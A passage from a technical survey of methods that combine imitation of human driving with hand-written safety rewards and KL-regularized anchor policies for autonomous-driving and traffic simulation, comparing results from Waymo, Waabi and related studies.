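where H, the entropy, is a bonus for keeping some randomness in the actions. The cloning term appears only in the actor's objective. The critic therefore looks ahead for collisions but not for departures from human driving, so an action that leads the car into an unfamiliar situation two seconds later carries no imitation penalty for that.

The hand-written reward adds an off-road term to the clearance penalty from the van example:

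R_off-road = clip(−1 − d_edge, −2, 0)

Here d_edge is the distance to the road edge in metres, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the value between −2 and 0. The off-road penalty therefore starts one metre inside the edge, reaches 1 at the edge and stops growing at 2, one metre beyond it. The reward has no term for progress, traffic rules or comfort, which Lu and colleagues left to imitation.

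The formula contains a single weight, λ, but the training program applied the two signals in separate updates. It made one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates, and the imitation updates used half the learning rate. The influence of imitation therefore depended on λ, the update ratio and the relative learning rate. Lu and colleagues chose all three by grid search.

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. Most segments are uneventful, so the researchers also used a classifier trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it. They used it to rank 4 million further segments by difficulty, then made separate training and test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and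 50%.

Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with three alternatives: behaviour cloning, SAC on the reward alone, and MGAIL, a version of adversarial imitation that trains through a differentiable simulator. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road, and progress is the distance the car covers as a share of the human's. The results below are averaged over three runs, after training on the hardest tenth.

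| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC, reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed less than half as often as cloning. It failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the strongest imitation method, and this is the figure Lu and colleagues give in their summary. On all scenes, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC and covered more distance. The difference in failures is about as large as the variation between runs, but it grows when both methods train on all the data, to 2.48% for MGAIL against 3.35% for BC-SAC. The safety reward therefore helped most where there were few demonstrations, and adversarial imitation did at least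 as well without it on ordinary driving.

The lost progress is expected, because the reward consists only of penalties. BC-SAC trained on all the data covered 95.3% of the human distance, although this figure varied by 8.6 points between runs, and it failed in 3.72% of the hardest scenes. Training on hard scenes probably triggers the penalties more often and so shifts the balance towards caution, even if λ stays the same.

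Lu and colleagues varied the weights on a smaller dataset. The failure rate was lowest at an intermediate imitation weight. Too little imitation made the driving less human-like and also increased failures, so the weighting did not simply trade safety against human-likeness. A small progress reward considerably increased the distance covered with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse. The lost distance was therefore partly due to the hand-written reward lacking a progress term, which was easy to add.

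Without the cloning term, the policy swerved more and often used the most extreme steering and acceleration available. With it, its actions were distributed much like the recorded ones.

### BC-SAC's failures and the effect of log replay

Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures from the hard scenes by cause.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clips something with its side while moving | 8 | 16 |
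| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| Enters the wrong lane or merges badly, and collides | 7 | 0 |
| Is hit by a replayed vehicle after diverging from the log | 15 | 6 |

Each column adds up to 40, so the table compares the types of failure, not how often failures happen. BC-SAC has fewer of the failures its reward directly penalises, clipping things and leaving the road. Its seven lane failures, against none for MGAIL, are consistent with a conflict between the two signals. R_safe penalises closeness to vehicles and to the road edge but has no term for lanes, so a car can move into a neighbouring lane to gain clearance without a penalty for changing lanes. Imitation discourages that move, but apparently not strongly enough in these scenes.

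The 15 collisions after divergence are harder to interpret because the other road users followed their recordings, so some of the collisions may be false alarms from log replay. Lu and colleagues used short segments to limit these false alarms, and they note that imitation also helps by keeping the car near the log.

Applying the shares to the failure rates on the hardest 1% of scenes gives a rough correction. BC-SAC has a divergence collision in about 1.0% of these scenes and some other failure in 1.6%, compared with 0.6% and 3.6% for MGAIL. BC-SAC's advantage on hard scenes therefore does not come from log replay, and would probably be larger with traffic that reacts.

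The comparison with the reward-only policy is less reliable. That policy covered only 71% of the human distance, so replayed cars had many chances to run into it. In one example, it slows down in an intersection and the car behind hits it. The failure table omits this policy, so we can't tell how many of its failures were of this kind. The same doubt applies to the finding that too little imitation increases failures. Staying close to the recorded path helps avoid collisions in log replay, so this kind of simulator will make imitation look safer than it is.

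### RTR: imitation along the whole drive

Zhang and colleagues at Waabi, another self-driving company, tested the difference between adding losses and scoring imitation along the whole drive. Their method, RTR (short for Reinforcing Traffic Rules), trains simulated highway traffic. It starts from a constraint: match human driving as closely as possible, with no collisions and no driving off the road. They then replace the constraint with a fixed penalty weight, so in practice they minimise

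(distance from the recorded drive) + w × (penalty for infractions)

Since w multiplies the penalty, it works like 1/λ, and a larger w means less imitation. The policy drives all the cars in the recorded scenes, and the distance term compares each car's resulting position with the human driver's. The vehicle model is differentiable, so training can trace a position error back through every earlier steering decision. Half the training scenes are staged cut-ins and hard braking, where only the penalty applies.

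One of the baselines adds a cloning loss to the reward, as BC-SAC does.

| Method | Cars in collisions, recorded scenes | Distance from the human after 5 s | Cars in collisions, staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.1% | 4.5 m | 17.0% |
| Imitation along the whole drive | 0.9% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
| Reward alone | 0.2% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| Cloning loss plus reward | 3.1% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
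| RTR | 0.4% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

Cloning plus reward ended up almost as far from the human drivers as the reward alone. Nearly all of its 47 m error was along the road, and only about 1 m was sideways. Zhang and colleagues explain that once the cars leave the recorded situations, only the reward gives a signal, and braking is the easiest way to satisfy it. RTR stayed about as close to the recordings as pure imitation did and had fewer collisions.

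This comparison probably understates how well adding losses works in general. The cloned policy here learned from 465 recordings of 20 seconds each, less than three hours in all, and 59% of its cars left the road. BC-SAC used millions of segments, and cloned policies trained on that data failed in only a few per cent of ordinary scenes. The more situations the recordings cover, the less it matters that the cloning term gives no signal outside them.

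In RTR's recorded scenes, the other cars react because the same policy drives them. The reward-only policy had the fewest collisions in those scenes, but in Waymo's study it failed twice as often as BC-SAC on ordinary scenes. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish whether log replay explains the different results (one uses highways, the other city streets), but one would expect this pattern if log replay had exaggerated the dangers of driving slowly.

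The balance between the two terms had little effect. Raising w from 1 to 10 changed the collision rate in staged scenes from 3.6% to 3.8%, within the margin of error, and reduced the distance from the human from 5.5 m to 5.1 m. As with RAIL, the penalty does not change which policy is best if human drivers commit no infractions, so the broad range of acceptable weights suggests that the two signals rarely conflict in the training scenes. The share of staged scenes had a larger effect, as raising it from 30% to 70% reduced collisions in those scenes from 4.1% to 3.5% but increased the distance from the human from 5.2 m to 6.1 m.

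In kinds of staged scene that were absent from training, 5.0% of cars also collided under RTR, compared with 11.8% under imitation alone. To check realism further, Zhang and colleagues generated data with each traffic model, trained a motion-prediction network on it and tested the network on real driving. The network's average error was 1.58 m with data from RTR, 1.75 m with data from imitation alone, 9.06 m with data from cloning plus reward and 15.42 m with data from the reward alone.

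### Fine-tuning a traffic model on a sum of rewards

Both BC-SAC and RTR learn from the two signals at the same time. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, first trained a traffic model by cloning and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on a true sum of rewards. For each road user at each step, the reward is

r = −(distance in metres from the recorded position) − w × (1 if touching another road user, otherwise 0)

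With w = 2, one time step in contact with another car carries the same penalty as being two metres out of place for one step. The model controls every road user in the scene, so the traffic reacts. Every simulation runs for its full length, so a road user can't avoid negative rewards by crashing early.

The summed reward still leads to sensible driving when the labels contain small errors. Suppose the recorded boxes of two cars overlap for ten steps although the cars never touched. At w = 2, repeating the recorded path loses 20 points, while moving 20 cm to one side for thirty steps loses 6. The policy should learn to move over slightly, which is harmless.

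Peng and colleagues measured the results with the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Fine-tuning a 1-million-parameter model raised its overall score from 0.490 to 0.597, while a cloned model ten times its size scored 0.549. The collision part of the score rose from 0.544 to 0.863, and the average distance from the recorded paths fell from 6.3 m to 2.4 m. Reinforcement learning without the cloning stage reached only 0.320 overall. Scores for some finer aspects of human driving got worse, such as the score for how quickly cars turn, which fell from 0.504 to 0.451.

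They then repeated the fine-tuning of this model with different collision weights.

| Collision weight w | Collision score | Overall score | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.834 | 0.590 | 2.41 m |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.597 | 2.44 m |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.595 | 2.84 m |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.594 | 3.06 m |

Without a collision penalty, the collision score had already reached 0.834, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from closed-loop training with the imitation reward and the rest from the hand-written penalty. When a study compares a cloned policy with one that has had both closed-loop training and a safety reward, it is easy to mistake the effect of the training for the effect of the safety reward. BC-SAC's comparison with cloning has this problem, but its comparison with MGAIL does not, because MGAIL also trains in the simulator.

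A heavier penalty also made the collision score worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that distance gives the policy information at every step, whereas collisions are rare and noisy, so a reward dominated by collisions is harder to learn from. If they are right, the decline at w = 10 is a case of imperfect training and not of conflict between the signals. (The collision score measures agreement with the recordings, not how often the cars collide.)

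Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, found that weighted penalties had a similar limit in a racing task. Plain imitation broke the safety constraints in 15% of episodes, and adding a penalty to the imitation loss, at the best weight they found, reduced this to about 6%. Their method instead alternates each imitation step with a block of steps that correct unsafe actions. It reduced violations to 1% of episodes without increasing lap time, but needed more computation.

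### Separate networks for the two signals

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue that the problem is training one network on both objectives. They say that fine-tuning a cloned planner on a reward can make it drift away from what it learned from people, and that alternating between the two objectives can leave it stuck where they conflict. Their system, PaIR-Drive, uses two branches. One learns to predict the human path. The other proposes variations on a path, such as moving left or slowing down, and learns from a simulator's reward which ones score well. It starts from the human path during training and from the first branch's predicted path in use. Another network, trained to estimate the reward, then picks the final plan.

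They tested it on the NAVSIM benchmarks with Transfuser, an existing planner trained by imitation, and compared it with ordinary GRPO fine-tuning. GRPO samples a group of plans for each scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Score for Transfuser | Imitation only | Then fine-tuned | With PaIR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, total | 84.0 | 87.9 | 89.7 |
| NAVSIM v1, comfort | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.1 |
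| NAVSIM v2, total | 79.7 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| NAVSIM v2, comfort across successive plans | 87.7 | 89.3 | 74.2 |

DiffusionDrive, a stronger imitation planner, gained less from PaIR-Drive, rising from 88.1 to 91.2 on the first version of the benchmark. The totals could rise while comfort fell because the formula gives comfort little weight. In the second version, comfort across successive plans has a weight of 2 out of 16, so losing 15 points on it lowers the total by about 2. Comfort may have fallen partly because PaIR-Drive builds a path from separate offsets. When Lian and colleagues tested PaIR-Drive without its branching structure, predicting whole paths gave a better total on the second version of the benchmark than predicting offsets, which they attribute to comfort.

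These results do not show that a conflict inside one network was the cause. Lian and colleagues did not measure whether the gradients of the two objectives opposed each other, and every fine-tuned planner in their tables scored higher than it had before fine-tuning. PaIR-Drive also has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it can compare several plans before choosing one. Adding the same reward estimator to the imitation-only DiffusionDrive raised its score from 88.1 to 90.2 without a second branch. The full PaIR-Drive system with several candidate plans reached 94.0, so selection accounts for only part of the gain.

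The training reward covers much the same things as the benchmark score: safety, staying on the drivable area, efficiency and comfort. A higher score therefore shows that the system optimises this reward well, but not whether people would prefer its driving. Even when PaIR-Drive started from the real human paths, it raised their score from 94.7 to 95.5. In scenes where the human had scored below 80 on the second benchmark, it raised the average from 50.0 to 60.8, mostly through better lane keeping and fewer traffic-light violations, but comfort across successive plans fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

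PaIR-Drive avoids choosing a λ, but it still favours the hand-written reward when the two signals disagree. It starts its search from the human path and replaces that path whenever a variation has a higher estimated reward. Lian and colleagues give two examples of bad human driving from the dataset: a car travelling in the opposite lane in Singapore and one turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. A planner that follows the reward will correct both, but it will also correct a driver who enters the opposite lane to get round a parked van.

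## Keeping a reward-trained policy close to human driving

PaIR-Drive starts from a human-like path and uses a reward to improve it. Other methods instead train the policy on a reward, usually in self-play, and penalize it for departing from an anchor policy, which is a frozen model of human driving. The reward can then be very short, because the anchor supplies some of what it leaves out. The anchor is especially important in self-play, because many ways of driving score equally well under a short reward and most of them are unlike human driving.

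### Many conventions with the same reward

Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. In game theory, a set of policies is an equilibrium if no driver can gain by changing policy alone, and a convention is one of several possible equilibria. Self-play, which trains a policy alongside copies of itself, tends towards some equilibrium, but a reward for safe arrival doesn't favour the human one. This doesn't matter in chess, because an equilibrium policy in a two-player game of pure competition is safe against any opponent. But a driving policy that has learned a different equilibrium from the human one can crash among people, even if it drives perfectly among its copies.

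Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed this with ten simulated drivers on a grid. Each driver earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 training runs, the drivers learned to keep left in some runs and right in others. A driver trained in one convention scored poorly among nine drivers trained in the other.

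They then added a cloning loss based on 20 observed actions, two for each driver. This was enough to steer self-play to the convention of the group the new driver would join. Cloning those 20 actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver. The observations were needed only to identify the convention, and the policy learned the rest of driving through self-play.

### The anchor policy in Diplomacy

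The anchoring method used in driving comes largely from research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent for this version entirely by self-play. Six copies of it decisively beat any single agent built from human data. One copy playing against six agents built from human data did badly, which suggests that self-play had found an equilibrium that human-like players don't use.

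*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an anchor that keeps a reward-maximising agent close to human behaviour. The agent plans each move to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of its policy from a cloned human policy. The paper mentions a self-driving car at a four-way stop as a case where following human convention matters more than finding a clever solution.

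With a fairly strong penalty, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it scored about 5% more than the same search with no penalty and predicted human moves better. A weak penalty therefore improved its play among human-like opponents, although the penalty nominally gives up some reward to make the agent more human-like.

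Starting self-play from a human policy does not have the same effect, because the policy can drift away from it during training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore kept the penalty throughout self-play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of its agent had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

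The training also varied the strength of the penalty, which was set at random for each simulated player, while the agent itself used a weak penalty in final play. The agent therefore learned to expect human-like play from others without having to follow it as closely itself. The equivalent in driving would be a car that departs from human habits when doing so is useful, among drivers who mostly keep to them.

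### How the penalty changes a single choice

Let τ(a) be the anchor's probability for action a. For a single choice, a policy π with anchor strength β maximises

Σ_a π(a) R_safe(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The second sum is D_KL(π ‖ τ). To find the best policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each anchor probability by an exponential function of the reward:

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(R_safe(a) / β) / Z

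Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives R_safe(a) = β log[π*(a) Z / τ(a)]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

In the van example, with the human shares as the anchor, the solution is:

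| Anchor strength β | Wait | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| 1 | 13% | 61% | 26% |
| Very large | 10% | 70% | 20% |

The ratio of the policy's probabilities for any two options is their ratio among human drivers, multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). R_safe is the same for waiting and passing wide, so at every value of β the policy passes wide twice as often as it waits, as people do. When rewards are equal, even a very weak anchor therefore determines how often the policy chooses each option.

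Conventions are harder to select, because the reward for following one depends on what other drivers do. Suppose two copies of a policy meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to its own right or its own left. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise each loses 1 point. The anchor keeps right 90% of the time.

With β = 0.2, the only policy that is a best response to itself keeps right 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.1, a second stable solution appears, in which all copies of the policy keep left more than 99.9% of the time. It is stable because a car that switched to the right alone would nearly always collide, and the weaker pull toward human driving isn't enough to outweigh that.

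The weaker anchor still makes the wrong convention less likely. Copies that repeatedly adjust to each other end up on the right if more than about 36% of them start there, compared with 50% without an anchor. An untrained policy that picks sides at random would therefore settle on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for games in which following a convention earns more reward the more others follow it. Using observed actions in training never shrinks the set of starting policies that lead to the observed convention, and suitable observations enlarge it.

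### Reversing the order of the divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and some methods penalise D_KL(τ ‖ π) instead. This version averages over the anchor's actions rather than the policy's. The policy then maximises

Σ_a π(a) R_safe(a) − λ Σ_a τ(a) log[τ(a) / π(a)]

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. For every action that the anchor might take, this means

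R_safe(a) + λ τ(a) / π(a) = ν

with the same constant ν, and therefore

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (ν − R_safe(a))

where ν makes the probabilities sum to one. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give the solutions for both orders. The constant ν usually has to be computed numerically, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) does with Newton's method.

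Adding a cloning loss produced the same formula in the van example. The two methods agree there because the only part of D_KL(τ ‖ π) that depends on the policy is the average of −log π(a) over the anchor's actions. That average is the cloning loss with the anchor as the demonstrator. Over a whole drive, however, a cloning loss covers only recorded situations, while the anchor can supply probabilities in any situation the policy reaches.

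With the reversed penalty at a strength of 0.2, the policy waits 24% of the time, passes close 29% of the time and passes wide 47% of the time, much as it does with the first version. The two versions differ far more when an action is very bad or very rare. The next example uses a strength of 0.075 and a penalty of 1 for crashing or leaving the road.

| Situation | With D_KL(π ‖ τ) | With D_KL(τ ‖ π) |
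|---|---|---|
| The anchor leaves the road 10% of the time | Policy leaves the road 2 times in 10 million | Policy leaves the road 0.7% of the time |
| Only a swerve that the anchor makes once in a million times avoids a crash | Policy swerves 38% of the time | Policy swerves 92.5% of the time |

With D_KL(π ‖ τ), a bad action's probability falls exponentially as its penalty grows, so the policy almost never takes the anchor's worst actions. But it can never take an action the anchor gives zero probability, and it is slow to adopt very rare ones. With D_KL(τ ‖ π), the policy can adopt a new action if the reward is high enough, but it must keep some probability on everything the anchor does. D_KL(π ‖ τ) is therefore riskier when the recordings lack emergency manoeuvres, and D_KL(τ ‖ π) is riskier when the anchor drives poorly.

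The Diplomacy agents and SPACeR use D_KL(π ‖ τ). Human-regularized PPO and the "pinch of human data" study use D_KL(τ ‖ π). Grill and colleagues show that the tree search in the game-playing program AlphaZero approximately uses this second order too. Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice of order critical in their games. Chang and colleagues tried both orders for a baseline, reported the better one, and say that their main conclusions did not change. These judgements concern overall performance, so the two orders could still differ in rare, dangerous situations.

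The three driving methods also put the KL penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, so their estimates of future returns don't include future departures from human driving. The same is true of the cloning term in BC-SAC. The single-choice formulas therefore describe only approximately how these methods behave and can't predict exact rates.

### Human-regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, were the first to try this in driving. They trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and called their version human-regularized PPO. A car earns 1 point for getting within two metres of its goal. A car that collides or leaves the road is removed from the scene, so it loses its chance of the point but receives no other penalty. They left out terms for safe distances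 and road rules, hoping the cars would learn these behaviours through imitation.

The anchor policy was trained by behavior cloning on 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. This data included only the recording car's path, because its positions were measured more accurately than those of the cars around it. The training loss weighted the KL term at 0.06 and the PPO term at 0.94.

| Share of cars | Cloned anchor | Self-play alone | Self-play with anchor |
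|---|---|---|---|
| Collide with copies, training scenes | 14.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Collide in log replay, training scenes | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Collide in log replay, new scenes | 14.4% | 27.3% | 14.65% |
| Leave the road in log replay, new scenes | 19.1% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Reach the goal in log replay, new scenes | 44.0% | 67.4% | 76.3% |

Both self-play policies did well when driving among copies of themselves. Among replayed human drivers, the unanchored policy collided about six times as often as it did among its copies, and anchoring roughly halved that collision rate. On new scenes, the anchored policy collided at least as often as the cloned policy it was anchored to, but it reached its goal far more often.

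The average figures understate how badly the unanchored policy coped with other traffic, because over 70% of the paths in the data cross no other vehicle's path. Where paths did cross, 40 to 65% of the unanchored cars collided. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the anchored cars' improvement to driving in a style closer to the recordings, which helped them anticipate others, and to keeping larger gaps.

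The anchored policy left the road more often than the unanchored one, and the gap grew with the weight on the anchor. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute this to the policy copying some of the anchor's bad actions. It did not copy most of them. Cars left the road more than 12% of the time when the recorded actions were replayed in the simulator, compared with 2 to 4% when the anchored policy drove among copies of itself.

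Cornelisse and Vinitsky also say it is theoretically unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for terms missing from the reward. In Diplomacy, the reward is the actual score of the game, so the penalty only has to select among good ways of playing. A driving reward omits much of what matters, so the penalty has to stand in for the missing terms.

### SPACeR: a larger anchor

The anchor in SPACeR is a traffic model trained on the whole Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes. Its input covers every road user in the scene, while the policy's input covers only what is within 50 metres of its own car. Chang and colleagues trained policies on different combinations of a goal reward, penalties for collisions and leaving the road, the log-probability reward described earlier, and the KL penalty.

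| Training signal | Realism score | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.70 | 14.43 m |
| Goal and log-probability reward | 0.69 | 21.05 m |
| Goal and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 m |
| Infraction penalties and KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.73 m |
| Infraction penalties, KL penalty and log-probability reward | 0.74 | 4.68 m |

The distance is the average gap between a simulated car and the human driver in the closest of several simulations. Adding the log-probability reward to the goal reward left the cars further from human paths than the task reward alone did, while the KL penalty brought them much closer. The second row apparently also lacks the infraction penalties in the task reward, so the cleanest comparison is between the second and third rows.

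Chang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people respond to the same situation in several ways, so maximising the likelihood of each action does not give a stable or sufficiently informative signal. The KL penalty also made the policy's actions more likely under the traffic model, but without the loss of variety that the log-probability reward caused.

The formula for the divergence supports this account:

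D_KL(π ‖ τ) = −E_π[log τ(a)] − H(π)

As in BC-SAC, H(π) is the policy's entropy. Penalising the divergence is therefore the same as rewarding both log-probability and entropy. In the van example, a log-probability reward with a weight of 1 makes passing close the best choice every time, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength makes the policy pass close 61% of the time.

A policy that always takes the most common human action should stay fairly close to human paths, so lost variety alone does not obviously explain why the distance rose to 21 metres. The termination bias described earlier may have contributed by encouraging cars to rush to their goals. The KL penalty lacks this bias because it acts on the loss at each step and does not accumulate over the drive. Chang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

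With the KL penalty, the realism score improved slightly even without the goal reward. Removing the penalty increased simulated pedestrians' and cyclists' distance from the recorded paths from 2.1 to 12.8 metres.

SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism and stayed 4.1 metres from the human paths, much better than the 0.716 and 12.3 metres of Chang and colleagues' own version of human-regularized PPO. The quality of the traffic model used as the anchor mattered little. When they anchored SPACeR to a small model that scored only 0.64 for realism, the policy still reached 0.73. The strength of the anchor may matter more, because human-regularized PPO became unstable at weights above 0.01, whereas SPACeR could use weights up to 1.

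SPACeR's trained policy is about 50 times smaller than the traffic model and simulates scenes about ten times as fast, so it could provide traffic for testing other driving systems. Chang and colleagues tested dozens of planners this way. The planners' scores matched their log-replay scores less closely when the policy drove the other cars than when the traffic model did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more. Unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement, so the test does not show which simulation is better.

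### Thirty minutes of human driving

The "pinch of human data" study by Cornelisse and colleagues again used small anchors, but with far more self-play. In 2024, a slow simulator had limited Cornelisse and Vinitsky to 140 million steps. The 2026 study used 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and trained each policy in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The reward consisted only of the +1 and −1 described earlier. The researchers cloned anchors using 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings of an expert driving a Waymo car by hand. They froze each anchor and trained a policy from scratch with a KL weight of 0.075. In tests, each policy drove one car among replayed road users in 10,000 new scenes.

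| Human driving behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaves the road | Reaches the goal with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle is in front and the car is moving towards it, which excludes many false alarms from log replay. Thirty minutes of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more made little further difference. A traffic model trained by imitation on the full dataset, about 52 days of driving, had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

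The anchored policies also had milder collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact changed the car's speed, a good predictor of injury. The average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s and the largest from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The share of impacts above 15 mph (6.7 m/s), where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

These averages and shares cannot come from the same set of collisions. If 23.3% of all the unanchored policy's impacts had exceeded 15 mph, the average would have been higher than 2.10 m/s, given the other shares in the study. The shares probably leave out contacts that did not change the car's speed. The anchored policy had only 62 at-fault collisions in this comparison, so its 2.0% share is a single severe impact.

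The anchor also changed the policies' pace. The average episode lasted 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without it and 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with it, and the error along the direction of travel fell by more than half, to 5.6 metres. Cornelisse and colleagues add that the anchored cars kept longer following distances, did not cut in and yielded at intersections.

In this case the anchor did more than choose between equally rewarded solutions, because it moved the policy to a slower, more human pace that earned less reward. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps but only 0.53 after 64.

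The slower policy also spends longer in traffic, where other cars can hit it. Collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of scenes with the 30-minute anchor. Because of the extra time in traffic, at-fault collisions fell more per second of driving, about fivefold, than they did per scene.

Road departures rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, which almost cancelled the benefit in the share of scenes without an incident (96.8% against 96.7%). The anchor is a plausible cause, since it reached its goal without an incident in only 37% of the replayed scenes, and the study used the order of the divergence that forces a policy to keep some of the anchor's bad actions. With better anchors, learned from 3 and 30 hours of recordings, the road-departure rate fell to 1.2% and 1.1%. A collision usually matters more than clipping the road edge, but the measure of incident-free scenes counts them equally.

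The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the anchor imitates. Self-play also took its roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours of traffic). Self-play needed this variety. When it used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, 14% of test scenes ended in an at-fault collision. Such data is much cheaper than recordings of good driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues argue, but it still comes from real traffic.

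### Harder scenes, simulated partners and the choice of anchor

Most of the 10,000 test scenes require little coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed the most other paths, and tested the policies on them with two kinds of traffic. The table gives at-fault collisions.

| Policy | Replayed traffic | Formula-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|
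| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| With 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| With 3-hour anchor | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| With 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation on 52 days of driving | 2.7% | not tested |

The 30-minute anchor still nearly halves collisions in replayed traffic, but the collision rate is almost four times as high as in ordinary scenes. The advantage over pure imitation disappears, since the difference between 2.6% and 2.7% is well within the margin of error. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the short Waymo scenes give the policy too little practice at difficult encounters. They also note that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that no driver could have avoided them.

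The smaller gain in formula-driven traffic matters because those cars react to the car being tested, while log replay favours any policy that stays close to the recorded driving. When Cornelisse and colleagues used 10,000 scenes for self-play instead of 50,000, the 30-minute anchor did not improve results in formula-driven traffic (3.5% with it, 3.2% without). The Diplomacy agents have played against people, but neither driving test includes human drivers.

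It is also unclear what makes a good anchor. The policy trained with the 30-minute anchor far outperformed the anchor itself, so self-play corrected most of the anchor's mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues cannot say how, or how much the result depends on the anchor's driving or the spread of its probabilities. The choice of anchor can matter, because the policy trained with the 10-minute anchor had more collisions overall than the one trained with no anchor (3.9% against 2.7%) and completed fewer scenes without an incident. The 10-minute anchor fitted new recordings much worse than the 30-minute one, so the penalty may have pulled the policy towards actions that no human driver would have taken.

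Cornelisse and colleagues propose using better anchors, practicing more on difficult scenes, and occasionally letting the anchor drive the other cars during training. The last idea resembles the Diplomacy agents' training, in which some simulated players stayed much closer to human play than others. The policy would then practice with cars that drive more like people than its own copies do, including making human mistakes.

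## How a biased hand-written reward changes the learned policy

An anchor can supply some of what a reward leaves out, but the policy still drifts towards whatever the reward scores too highly. To see how far it drifts, write the hand-written reward as the intended objective plus an error:

R_safe(s, a) = R*(s, a) + b(s, a)

The bias b is positive where the reward is too high and negative where it is too low. If the reward has no term for passenger comfort, for example, b equals the missing discomfort penalty whenever the car brakes hard. Nobody can compute b, because nobody has written down R*, but simple algebra shows which errors matter.

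### Errors that change the ranking and errors that don't

Expected returns add up in the same way as rewards, so J_safe(π) = J*(π) + J_b(π) for every policy π. Suppose π is truly better than π′. R_safe ranks them the wrong way round when

J_b(π′) − J_b(π) > J*(π) − J*(π′)

The left side is the extra bias that π′ collects, and the right side is the true advantage of π. An error is therefore harmless if its total is the same for every policy.

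A constant error k per step passes this test if every drive has the same number of steps T, because it then adds k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. Potential-based shaping also passes this test.

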